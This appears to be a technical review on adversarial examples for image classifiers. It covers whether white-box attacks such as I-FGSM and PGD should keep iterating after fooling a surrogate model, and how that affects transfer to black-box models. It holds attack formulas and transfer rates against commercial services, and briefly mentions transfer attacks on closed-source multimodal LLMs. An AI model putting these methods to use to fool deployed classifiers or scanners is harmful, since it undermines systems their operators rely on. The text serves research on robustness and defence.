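# Continuing a White-Box Attack After It Succeeds: Effects on Transfer to Black-Box Models and on Attribution Analysis

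## White-box attacks, surrogate models and transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, though a person would still classify it correctly. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and uses them to find the small changes that most increase its error. The altered input often fools other models too, including ones the attacker has never inspected, an effect called transfer. Standard attacks run for a fixed number of steps, so they often keep altering the input after the first model misclassifies it. These extra steps matter to attackers who want transfer. They also matter for some methods of attribution (scoring how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output), because those methods compute their scores from the path an attack takes.

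### From an image to a label

An image classifier turns pixel values into a list of numbers, one per class. These raw numbers are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the model's label. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Take a model with three classes that gives a picture of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

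J(x, y) = −log p(y)

Here x is the image and y is its true label. The loss in the example is 0.41. It would be zero if the model assigned cat a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to increase it.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. Crossing it changes the model's label, for example from cat to dog, but the loss changes continuously. In a two-class model, the true class has probability 0.5 at the boundary and the loss is 0.69. The loss keeps rising as the input moves further into the wrong region, so a procedure that increases the loss does not automatically stop when the label changes.

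### What the attacker may change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Much later work fixes the size of the change in advance. The attacker may then use any altered image x′ that stays within a perturbation budget ε, usually a limit on how far each pixel value may move:

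|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A common setting is ε = 16/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used it throughout their review and benchmark of transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had chosen the same limit in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because people perceive changes of that size only as slight noise, if at all.

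An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any label other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the target class c, which the attacker chose beforehand. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the untargeted attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the image inside the budget with the highest J(x′, y). In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the image with the lowest J(x′, c).

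### One step, then many

Both searches need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇J. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, computes all the entries in a single backward pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient once, in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

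x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function replaces every positive gradient entry with +1 and every negative one with −1, so each pixel value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The sizes of the entries don't affect the step because the budget limits each pixel value separately. For a small change η, the loss rises by about Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i. Each term is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, however small gᵢ is, and the total rise is then about ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this sum has 150,528 terms. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of many changes, each too small to notice, adding up to a large change in the output.

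The calculation assumes that the gradient at the original image stays accurate all the way to the edge of the budget. In deep networks it often does not. Kurakin and colleagues therefore applied the method repeatedly with a smaller step size α, computing a fresh gradient each time:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) )

The clipping, or projection, moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues named this iterative attack the basic iterative method (BIM), but papers on transfer mostly call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. The targeted version subtracts the step instead of adding it and uses the loss for the target class, J(xₙ, c).

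Suppose two pixels have original values of 120 and 60, with ε = 8 and α = 3, so the first may range from 112 to 128 and the second from 52 to 68. After two iterations, their values are 126 and 54. In the third iteration, the gradient is +0.020 for the first pixel and +0.003 for the second. Both signs are +1, so both pixels rise by three levels, to 129 and 57, even though the loss is almost seven times as sensitive to the first. Because 129 is outside the first pixel's range, the projection returns it to 128. The loss has risen by roughly 0.020 × 2 + 0.003 × 3 = 0.049. The second pixel has moved back towards its original value because its gradient changed sign. The first is now at its upper limit, so later iterations can only keep it there or lower it.

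The attacker chooses the number of steps before the run, and in the following examples the choice does not depend on when the label changes. For a budget of 16 levels, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of one level each, enough to reach the edge. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set the step size α to ε/T for a run of T steps, which makes projection unnecessary because the steps cannot add up to more than the budget ε. Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for ten steps of 1.6/255 and targeted attacks for 300 steps. Three hundred steps of that size in one direction would cover thirty times the budget, so projection is needed to keep the perturbation within it.

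Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but begins at a random point inside the budget. In *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, the random start adds a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε to each pixel value. Mądry and colleagues started 100,000 such runs around each of several small images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few iterations, and the final losses were very similar although the end points were far apart. An attacker can thus reach many different altered images with about the same loss on the attacked model, but cannot tell from that loss which of them would also fool another model.

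### Models the attacker cannot inspect

All of these methods need gradients, which an attacker often cannot get. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at best submit inputs and read the answers.

An attacker who lacks the gradient can query the black-box model repeatedly instead. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Even that may be too many, and Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, point to rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion. Some attackers cannot query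 at all, such as a malware author whose program has to get past a scanner the author cannot access.

Alternatively, the attacker can build the example on a surrogate model, whose parameters they have, and send only the finished image to the black-box model. The surrogate may be a public network for the same task, or the attacker may train one. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained theirs on the answers to 800 queries, and classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google then misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting examples. They used the queries only to make the surrogate, not to refine individual examples.

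Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked a black-box model without querying it to train a surrogate. They built adversarial images on public networks and sent them to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Most of the untargeted examples worked. Of the targeted examples built on the network VGG-16, 57% received a label that the researchers judged unrelated to the picture, but only 2% received a label close to the intended one.

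Liu and colleagues examined decision boundaries to explain why attacks transfer. They shifted one photograph, of an anemone fish, along VGG-16's gradient direction and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded the labels that five networks gave at each point. The regions where the networks still gave the right label nearly coincided, so an image that has left one region has a fair chance of having left the others. Yet across their test images, the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, so the direction that increases the surrogate's loss fastest is a poor guide to the direction that does so for another model. VGG-16's correct region also contained a small hole where it gave wrong labels, which the other four networks lacked. An attack that ends in such a hole fools the surrogate but probably no other model. They observed both the overlap and the hole for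 only one photograph, in one plane.

### Measuring transfer

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples built on the surrogate that fool a given black-box model. Wang and colleagues compute it over all examples, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only the examples that did, so an attack's failures on the surrogate don't lower its rate. A targeted attack succeeds only if the black-box model outputs the attacker's chosen class, which is much harder to achieve. When Liu and colleagues built targeted examples on single networks in 2016, the other networks gave the intended label between 0 and 4% of the time.

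The two results below, nine years apart, compare the one-step and iterative untargeted attacks, with all examples counted. ViT is a vision transformer, very different in design from ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network.

| Study and surrogate | Attack | Surrogate fooled | Black-box models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Inception-v3 | FGSM | 72.3% | Inception-v4 28.2%, ResNet-152 25.3% |
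| Dong and colleagues, Inception-v3 | I-FGSM | 100.0% | Inception-v4 22.8%, ResNet-152 16.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | FGSM | 49.2% | VGG-16 54.6%, ViT 11.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 99.6% | VGG-16 36.5%, ViT 7.5% |

Iterating makes the attack almost certain to succeed on the surrogate but less likely to transfer to other models. Comparing FGSM with I-FGSM does not show how continuing after success affects transfer, because the two attacks differ in perturbation size as well as in number of steps. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε in one step, whereas I-FGSM, with T steps of size ε/T, changes a pixel by less than ε whenever its gradient changes sign during the run. In addition, a score measured at the end of a run combines the effects of the steps before success with those of the steps after it.

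The earliest figures on transfer, however, show a benefit from going further past the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues made the smallest perturbations that would fool one small digit classifier, and a second network with different layer sizes misclassified 26.2% of the results. When they enlarged the same perturbations from an average of 0.062 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the rate rose to 98%. Random noise of that larger size caused an error rate of only 2.8%. But the perturbations also grew, and an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget may not be able to enlarge them.

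Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* that once the surrogate is fooled, further steps help the example work on models with other architectures or parameters, aided by refinements such as momentum and random rescaling of the image. But each step still follows the surrogate's gradient and uses no information about any other model. An attacker who has fooled the surrogate but cannot test the image on the black-box model has to decide whether to continue the attack.

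## What counts as a post-success iteration

Measuring the effect of continuing an attack requires a fixed point at which the attacker could have stopped. Let xₙ be the image after n updates and f(xₙ) the label that the surrogate gives it. The crossing step s of an untargeted attack is the first iteration that produces a wrong label:

s = min { n : f(xₙ) ≠ y }

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(xₙ) = c. The post-success iterations of a run of T steps are steps s + 1 to T. An attack that runs for ten steps and first succeeds at the second therefore has eight post-success iterations, and an attack that never succeeds has none.

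The crossing step depends on the attack as well as the image. Researchers who study adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, use the crossing step, which they call "least PGD steps", to estimate how close an image lies to the decision boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that this estimate can be unreliable. On one image, PGD's loss almost stopped rising at the 14th step, and the attack had still not crossed the boundary after 50 steps. A variant with momentum and an adjustable step size crossed at about the 15th step. So two attacks with the same T can have very different numbers of post-success iterations on the same image. The count is also coarse, because two images that both cross at step 2 may end that step at different distances past the boundary.

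### The same update before and after success

I-FGSM does not check whether the attack has succeeded, and it applies the same update whatever label the surrogate predicts. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) still presents the standard transfer attack in this form, with one loss and one update rule for every step.

Nor does the gradient change abruptly at the crossing. For the cross-entropy loss it equals

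∇J = Σₖ pₖ ∇(zₖ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes k

Each update is therefore meant to raise the logits of the wrong classes relative to that of the true class, with more weight on the classes to which the model already assigns a higher probability. The update barely changes when the label does. Suppose the cat picture has logits of 1.5 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 0 for fox just before the crossing, and 1.4, 1.5 and 0 just after it. The weight on dog rises from 0.43 to 0.47, and the weight on fox stays at 0.10.

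An attack that responds to success needs an explicit check. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, added one to PGD for adversarial training. Their version checks the label before each update and allows only τ more updates once the label is wrong. With s = 4 and τ = 2, it returns x₆, whereas an ordinary ten-step attack would return x₁₀. Setting τ to zero stops the attack at the crossing, and setting it to the full number of steps makes the attack ordinary PGD. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the rule as a stopping time, min(s + τ, T) in the symbols used here, with τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues wanted few post-success iterations because images pushed far across the boundary end up among natural images of another class, and a model has trouble learning from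 the mixture.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the attack first looks quickly for any perturbation that misleads the surrogate, and the remaining steps are meant only to make the example work on other models, not to do better against the surrogate. This may well be why an attacker chooses ten steps when two would mislead the surrogate. But it is wrong about what the standard attack computes, because iteration 9 follows the surrogate's loss exactly as iteration 1 did.

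Momentum and rescaling, the refinements they credit with helping the later steps, also start at the first iteration in their formulas, so any benefit to transfer could come from the steps before the crossing. One way to test this would be to run the attack twice, with a refinement on only after step s in one run and only before step s in the other, and compare the results on black-box models.

According to Suya and colleagues, once the surrogate's label is wrong, further steps can only change the model's probabilities, raising that of the target class in a targeted attack or lowering that of the true class in an untargeted one. In their tests, the success rate on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, so most iterations in each run were post-success.

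### Steps, size and loss

"More iterations" can mean more updates, a larger perturbation or a higher loss on the surrogate, and the usual settings increase all three together. For example, with a budget of ε = 16 levels, T = 10 and a step size of ε/T = 1.6, an image that the surrogate misclassifies after step 2 has changed by at most 3.2 levels in any pixel value. If the attacker continues to step 10, each value can change by up to 16 levels. If the ten-step image transfers better, the cause may be the eight extra gradients or the larger perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with enlarged perturbations suggests that size alone can have a large effect.

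A slightly larger step size helps separate the two. The table gives the largest possible change in any pixel value after a given number of updates, with ε = 16.

| Updates made | Step size 1.6 | Step size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 16 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 16 | 16 |

With a step size of 2, a pixel value whose gradient never changes sign reaches the budget at step 8. Steps 9 and 10 cannot raise the maximum change any further, so what they add comes mostly from better optimisation within the budget. Some of it can also come from larger changes to other pixel values. A value that moved up seven times and down once has changed by only 12 levels after eight steps and can gain another four. The average change can therefore keep growing after the largest change has reached the budget, and reporting only ε does not show this growth.

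Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, dropped the rule α = ε/T. They ran ten step sizes, from 1.6 to 16, for 50 iterations each. At the smallest step size, the projection removed nothing in the tenth iteration and began to cut the perturbation visibly in the eleventh. The remaining 39 iterations continue the attack with the budget already limiting the perturbation.

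Another control is to stop the attack when it first succeeds and enlarge the perturbation. In the example, multiplying the step-2 perturbation by five brings its largest changes to 16 levels. If each pixel value moved in the same direction in both steps, the result is exactly the FGSM image. A larger maximum change cannot explain any advantage the ten-step image has over this enlarged one.

The surrogate's loss has to be measured separately from the perturbation's size, because the loss can rise while the size stays the same. A late iteration may move some pixel values away from the original and others back towards it, so that the loss rises but the average change does not. Whether the new combination of pixel values also misleads another model is a separate question from whether a larger perturbation does.

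### Running longer and running again

When the step size is ε/T, raising T also changes the steps before the attack succeeds. Doubling T from 10 to 20 halves the step size to 0.8 levels, so the two runs differ from the first update. The longer run is therefore not a continuation of the shorter one, even though both have the same perturbation budget. If the surrogate changes its label at a perturbation of about 3.2 levels, the attack succeeds at about step 4 instead of step 2, and the number of post-success iterations grows from 8 to 16.

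Suya and colleagues avoided this problem in their 100-iteration test by testing the image from each iteration of a single run on the black-box models. The images at iterations 40 and 100 therefore differ only by 60 further updates. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, varies the budget and the iteration count in separate experiments. One uses eight budgets from 0.01 to 0.08, always with a step size of a tenth of the budget. The other varies the iteration count from 10 to 400 and keeps the other settings fixed.

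*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) reports that I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM when it has enough iterations, which reverses the usual ranking from short runs. However, step size increases along with step count in this comparison, and a larger step size also changes how the attack reaches the boundary and how soon it uses up the budget. The result alone therefore does not show that the post-success iterations caused the improvement.

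### Extra steps for other purposes

Some attacks keep iterating after success for reasons unrelated to other models. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, distinguishes fixed-budget attacks from minimum-norm (or minimum-distance) attacks. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, optimise the loss within a limit on the perturbation's size. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification. If a minimum-norm attack first succeeds with a change of 3.2 levels, it uses its later iterations to look for a smaller change that still works, perhaps 2.5 levels, while a fixed-budget attack would continue towards its limit of 16.

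More optimisation therefore brings the image closer to the surrogate's boundary in one case and usually takes it further away in the other. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which combines minimum-distance attacks to evaluate robustness, some of the selected attacks used only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because optimising further rarely improved the perturbation. This does not show when a transfer attack should stop. *PGD-Imp* (2024) also aims for small changes, but gets them by stopping each image's run as soon as the classifier misclassifies it, so it has no post-success iterations.

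Another kind of extra step keeps an attack working after the image is saved. Common formats such as PNG and JPEG store pixel values as integers, but steps of 1.6 levels produce fractions. Ordinary rounding turns 103.2 into 103, and many such small changes can restore the correct label. *DMS* (2024), short for "Do More Steps", computes one more gradient and rounds each fractional value up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. So 103.2 becomes 104 if a brighter pixel raises the loss. If the attack still fails, a second stage selects a fifth of the pixel values by their attribution scores and shifts them by one level.

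After ordinary rounding, 86.19% of the I-FGSM examples made from ImageNet images with Inception-v3 still fooled that network, compared with 100% with DMS. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps its perturbations small, the success rates were 24.59% with ordinary rounding and 97.59% with DMS. DMS also transferred better than three plain rounding methods in 854 of 864 comparisons that used Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 as surrogates. The first stage of DMS follows the same gradient as a post-success iteration, but it moves each value by less than one integer pixel level and preserves a success the attacker already had before rounding. For an attacker who sends image files, s should therefore be the first iteration whose rounded image is misclassified.

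### Cases that strain the definition

An image can cross the decision boundary and come back, because a fixed-size sign step can overshoot a narrow region of wrong labels and projection can undo part of a change. Suppose the surrogate labels a cat image cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog from x₀ to x₅. The crossing step is 2 and the post-success iterations are 3, 4 and 5, yet iteration 4 starts from an image that the surrogate classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues' check would not count that iteration towards τ, because it counts only updates that start from a misclassified image. Counting every iteration after the first crossing is simpler, provided that the experimenter records the label at every step and can separate out the runs that return.

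An attack that continues after finding an adversarial example can even end on an input that the model classifies correctly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) call this a "silent success" in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image whether or not it was adversarial. When they attacked a neural network that detects Windows malware, 12% of the runs had this fault. They propose returning the point with the best loss on the whole path. For a transfer attack, this guarantees that a successful run returns an example that works on the surrogate, but the surrogate's loss may be a poor guide to which point will work on other models.

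Pintor and colleagues also criticise AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness, for returning the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This distorts transfer tests, since a perturbed image that failed on the surrogate might still have fooled another model. Runs without a crossing step therefore belong in the overall transfer success rate, but they cannot be used to estimate the effect of post-success iterations.

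DI-FGSM, which Xie and colleagues used as a baseline, computes its gradient on a version of the image that it randomly resizes and pads with a set probability, 0.7 in their experiments. The surrogate may therefore misclassify the plain image but still classify a transformed copy correctly. Because the attacker sends the plain image, the surrogate's label for that image should determine s. Later iterations can still serve an ordinary white-box purpose by fooling the surrogate on the copies it still classifies correctly.

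When an attack uses several surrogates, each has its own crossing step. Xie and colleagues attacked four networks at once, giving them equal weight. If such an attack fools the networks at steps 2, 3, 5 and 9, steps 3 to 9 come after success on the first network but still use gradients from others that give the right label. Those gradients carry information about a second model, which a single surrogate cannot provide. An experiment on post-success iterations should therefore start counting when all the members are wrong at once. Using the label of their combined output instead is unsafe, because it can be wrong while one member is still right. For example, if one network gives cat and dog the logits 1 and 5, and another gives them 3 and 1, the averages are 2 and 3, so the ensemble predicts dog while the second network still correctly predicts cat.

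Finally, some surrogates do not output a label. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack aimed at commercial models that process both images and text. The attack aligns the features of one image with those of another over a preset 100 to 500 iterations. A researcher could define success as a chosen degree of similarity, but a different threshold would change the iteration at which the attack succeeds. For attacks of this kind, researchers can compare shorter runs with longer ones but cannot determine which iterations came after success.

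## Margin: why going further past the boundary could help

An image that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of another model's. The main argument for post-success iterations is that they reduce this risk, and it runs in three steps:

1. Later iterations move the image further past the surrogate's boundary.
2. Other models' boundaries lie close to the surrogate's in the same direction.
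3. So an image deeper in the surrogate's wrong region has crossed more of those boundaries.

The usual measure of depth is the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes:

m(x) = z_y − max z_k, over the wrong classes k

The margin is positive while the model predicts the correct label, zero at the boundary, and negative once an untargeted attack has succeeded. If an attack changes the cat picture's logits from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 to −1.0, 3.0 and 0.5, the margin falls from 1 to −4. For a targeted attack, the useful quantity is the target class's lead, which is its logit minus the highest other logit and is positive once the attack has succeeded.

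Neither number is a distance between images. Suppose one network's logits are always ten times another's. The two networks give every image the same label, but the first network's margins are ten times as large. Margins can therefore show whether an image is moving further past the boundary during one run, but comparing them across models is risky.

### How the loss pushes after success

The cross-entropy loss can be written as J = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating it with respect to the logits gives

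∂J/∂z_y = −(1 − p_y), and ∂J/∂z_k = p_k for each wrong class k

An untargeted attack raises J, so it pushes the true logit down with strength 1 − p_y and each wrong logit up with strength p_k. For the original cat picture, where p_y is 0.67, the push on the cat logit is 0.33. Once the attack has lowered the cat probability to 0.05, the push is 0.95.

A targeted attack lowers J(x, c), which pushes the target logit up with strength 1 − p_c. This strength starts near 1, when the target class is improbable, and shrinks as the attack succeeds, falling to 0.01 at p_c = 0.99. The table compares the two attacks in a two-class model, where the target class is the wrong class.

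| Lead of the wrong class | Its probability | Push in an untargeted attack | Push in a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

For untargeted attacks, later steps should take the image further past the boundary. The loss and the margin are closely tied, since once the margin m is negative, the loss lies between −m and −m + log K, where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, log K is 6.9, so a loss of 12 means the margin is at least 5.1 below zero. The perturbation budget still limits how far the attack can go, and in Mądry and colleagues' runs the loss soon levelled off.

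For targeted attacks, the cross-entropy loss does much worse. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images during targeted attacks on ResNet-50. In the first few iterations, the logits of the target class and its two strongest rivals all rose quickly, and so did the target's lead over those rivals (the margin). Then the lead stopped growing and the logits fell together, so further iterations changed the image without increasing its margin.

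*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) replaced the cross-entropy loss with the logit loss, −z_c. The gradient of this loss with respect to the target logit always has magnitude 1, however confident the surrogate already is. In the paper's experiments, attacks using the logit loss transferred better than those using cross-entropy, and the difference grew with the number of iterations.

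Weng and colleagues proposed three versions of what they call logit calibration. Two keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the logits before the softmax. The simplest divides every logit by a constant temperature T. With T = 5, a lead of 10 becomes 2, and in the two-class model the push on the rescaled logit is 0.12 instead of 0.00005. The second divides by the current gap between the two highest logits. The rescaled gap is then always 1, so the target's probability can't exceed 0.73 and the push never falls below 0.27. The third drops the cross-entropy loss and minimises the angle between the image features that enter the final layer and that layer's weights for the target class.

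### What "vanishing" means when the step size is fixed

Each I-FGSM step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. The vanishing gradient that these papers use to explain the weakness of cross-entropy therefore cannot by itself slow the attack. In a two-class model, the gradients of the targeted and untargeted attacks at any given image differ only by a positive factor once each is written as the direction to move in, so both attacks would take exactly the same step, even at a lead of 10. Something else has to connect the vanishing gradient with the results.

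Rounding probably doesn't explain what happens in ordinary networks at a lead of about 10, because a push of 0.00005 is far too large for 32-bit arithmetic to round to zero. Rounding can stop an attack when the logits are much larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined defensive distillation, a training method that enlarges them. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and to 482 in the distilled one. With logits of that size, the gradient is so small that it rounds to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient's sign stops moving.

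Gradient size can also matter through momentum. An attack with momentum takes the sign of a running sum of gradients, so a larger gradient can count for more. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) describes "noise curing", a problem in which successive updates become too similar as the gradients shrink. Suppose the early gradients for one pixel value add up to +1 and every later gradient is −0.01. If the sum doesn't decay, that pixel value will take more than 100 later steps to change direction.

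Whether early gradients dominate the momentum depends on the formula. In the version that Zhao and colleagues give, the attack divides each new gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries before adding it, which removes the difference in size between gradients. The algorithm in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds each new gradient without dividing it, so early gradients can dominate.

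The third explanation is that a higher temperature changes the direction of the step as well as the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient weights each rival class by its probability. These weights all shrink as the attack succeeds, but their proportions still affect the sign of the combined gradient. If the target leads dog by 6 and fox by 9, dog receives about 95% of the total weight on rivals and fox about 5%. Raising the temperature to T = 5 changes the shares to 65% and 35%.

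Weng and colleagues show that at a very high temperature, the weights become almost equal across classes and the gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the logit loss. Consistent with this, the targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 iterations was 72.3% with T = 100 and 71.8% with the logit loss, compared with 42.7% with ordinary cross-entropy. The best temperature in that comparison was 5, at 77.8%.

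Their account is not entirely consistent, though. They attribute the plateau in the lead to the gradient's size, but they say the logit loss and high temperatures agree because sign steps ignore size. Both could be true if size matters through momentum. However, they and Zhao and colleagues used momentum in every attack in their main comparisons of losses, so those results cannot separate the effect of momentum from the effect of direction.

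It is also unclear whether these losses increase the lead. The Carlini–Wagner loss does so directly, by increasing the target logit and decreasing the strongest rival's. Zhao and colleagues found that it did 20% worse on average than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They suggest that suppressing rivals limits how high the target logit gets. Weng and colleagues also observed that the logit loss raises the rivals' logits considerably during a long run.

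Dividing by the top-two gap was meant to keep the lead growing, but it reached only 23.0% success when the target was the class the model ranked last, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss. Zeng and colleagues tested an attack that suppresses several high-confidence rivals at once, and its average success from ResNet-50 was 40.9%, slightly above the logit loss at 38.6%. A large lead may help, but how the attack obtains it seems to matter too.

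### Where other models' boundaries lie

Moving an input further past the surrogate's decision boundary helps only if the other models' boundaries are close enough to cross. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distance between models' boundaries for handwritten digits and Android malware. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network for each task. From each test input, they moved along a straight line in steps of 0.05 until a model changed its label. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between two models' distances along the same line.

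Distances were measured from each input along three kinds of line: towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input that the model put in another class. In all three directions, for most pairs of models, the distance between the two models' decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either boundary.

In the adversarial direction, the surrogate network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the gap to another network's boundary was 0.32. An attacker who covers both distances travels 1.96 units, only about a fifth further than needed to fool the surrogate. When the black-box model was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63 and the total was 2.27. The attack used perturbations of length 5, well beyond both totals.

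These figures support the second step of the argument, with some limits. They are averages of absolute differences, so they include cases where the black-box boundary came first and the attacker didn't need to go further. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger with the SVM as the surrogate, which Tramèr and colleagues think was due to how their SVM handled multiple classes. The measurements also follow one straight line, while an iterative attack can change direction at every step.

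Later evidence is limited. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) notes that most work had examined the boundary of a single model and rarely compared boundaries between models. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also measured distances to a network's own boundary. Within subspaces, the distance grew with each added dimension, mostly over the first few, so how far an attacker must go depends strongly on direction, even within one network.

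### A linear example

Two linear classifiers make the role of direction clear. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the surrogate's boundary and 1.2 units from the black-box model's, each measured along the line perpendicular to that boundary (its normal). The attacker moves along the surrogate's normal. If the cosine of the angle between the two normals is 0.5, every unit of movement brings the image only half a unit closer to the black-box boundary. The attack must therefore travel

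1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4 units

and 1.4 of these come after the surrogate has changed its label. If the cosine were 1, the attacker would need only 0.2 extra units. At 0.1 the total rises to 12. At zero, the image moves parallel to the black-box boundary and no distance is enough, and with a negative cosine it moves away. Tramèr and colleagues' inter-boundary distance already includes this effect, because they measured it along the attack direction. In the example it would be 1.4, although the two boundaries are almost equally far from the image.

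The same cosine appears in a more general result by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* For a perturbation of length ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, they approximate the rise in the black-box model's loss as

Δℓ ≈ ε · cos θ · ‖∇ℓ‖

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients and ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the black-box model's gradient. At a fixed positive cosine, a perturbation twice as long raises the black-box loss twice as much. This supports going further, but the formula contains no count of iterations. It also uses the gradients at the original image, and their angle may change along the way, which is one reason that later steps could do harm.

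Demontis and colleagues tested how the cosine between two models' gradients relates to transfer, using images of the digits 8 and 9 and training each surrogate on 5,900 images that the black-box model had not seen. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had significantly higher transfer success relative to a direct attack. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained models to have gradients more nearly perpendicular to those of a reference model, and transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell as the alignment fell. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the training changed the alignment, though it may have changed other properties of the models as well.

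Untargeted attacks often transfer between networks even though Liu and colleagues found that the networks' gradients are almost perpendicular. The size of the budget may explain part of this. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack fooled Inception-v3 with perturbations of average length 0.32, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Changing every value in a 299 by 299 colour image by 16 levels produces a perturbation of length 32.5, about a hundred times as long.

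If the black-box boundary were also 0.32 away and both models were linear, a cosine of 0.01 would be enough to cross it at the full budget, while an image that stopped just past the surrogate's boundary would need a cosine near 1. This calculation is rough because real networks are not linear over such distances, but it suggests that moving further could matter much more on large images than on digits. It doesn't show that the attacker needs more iterations, because FGSM covers the whole distance in one step.

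### Cases where the boundaries do not line up

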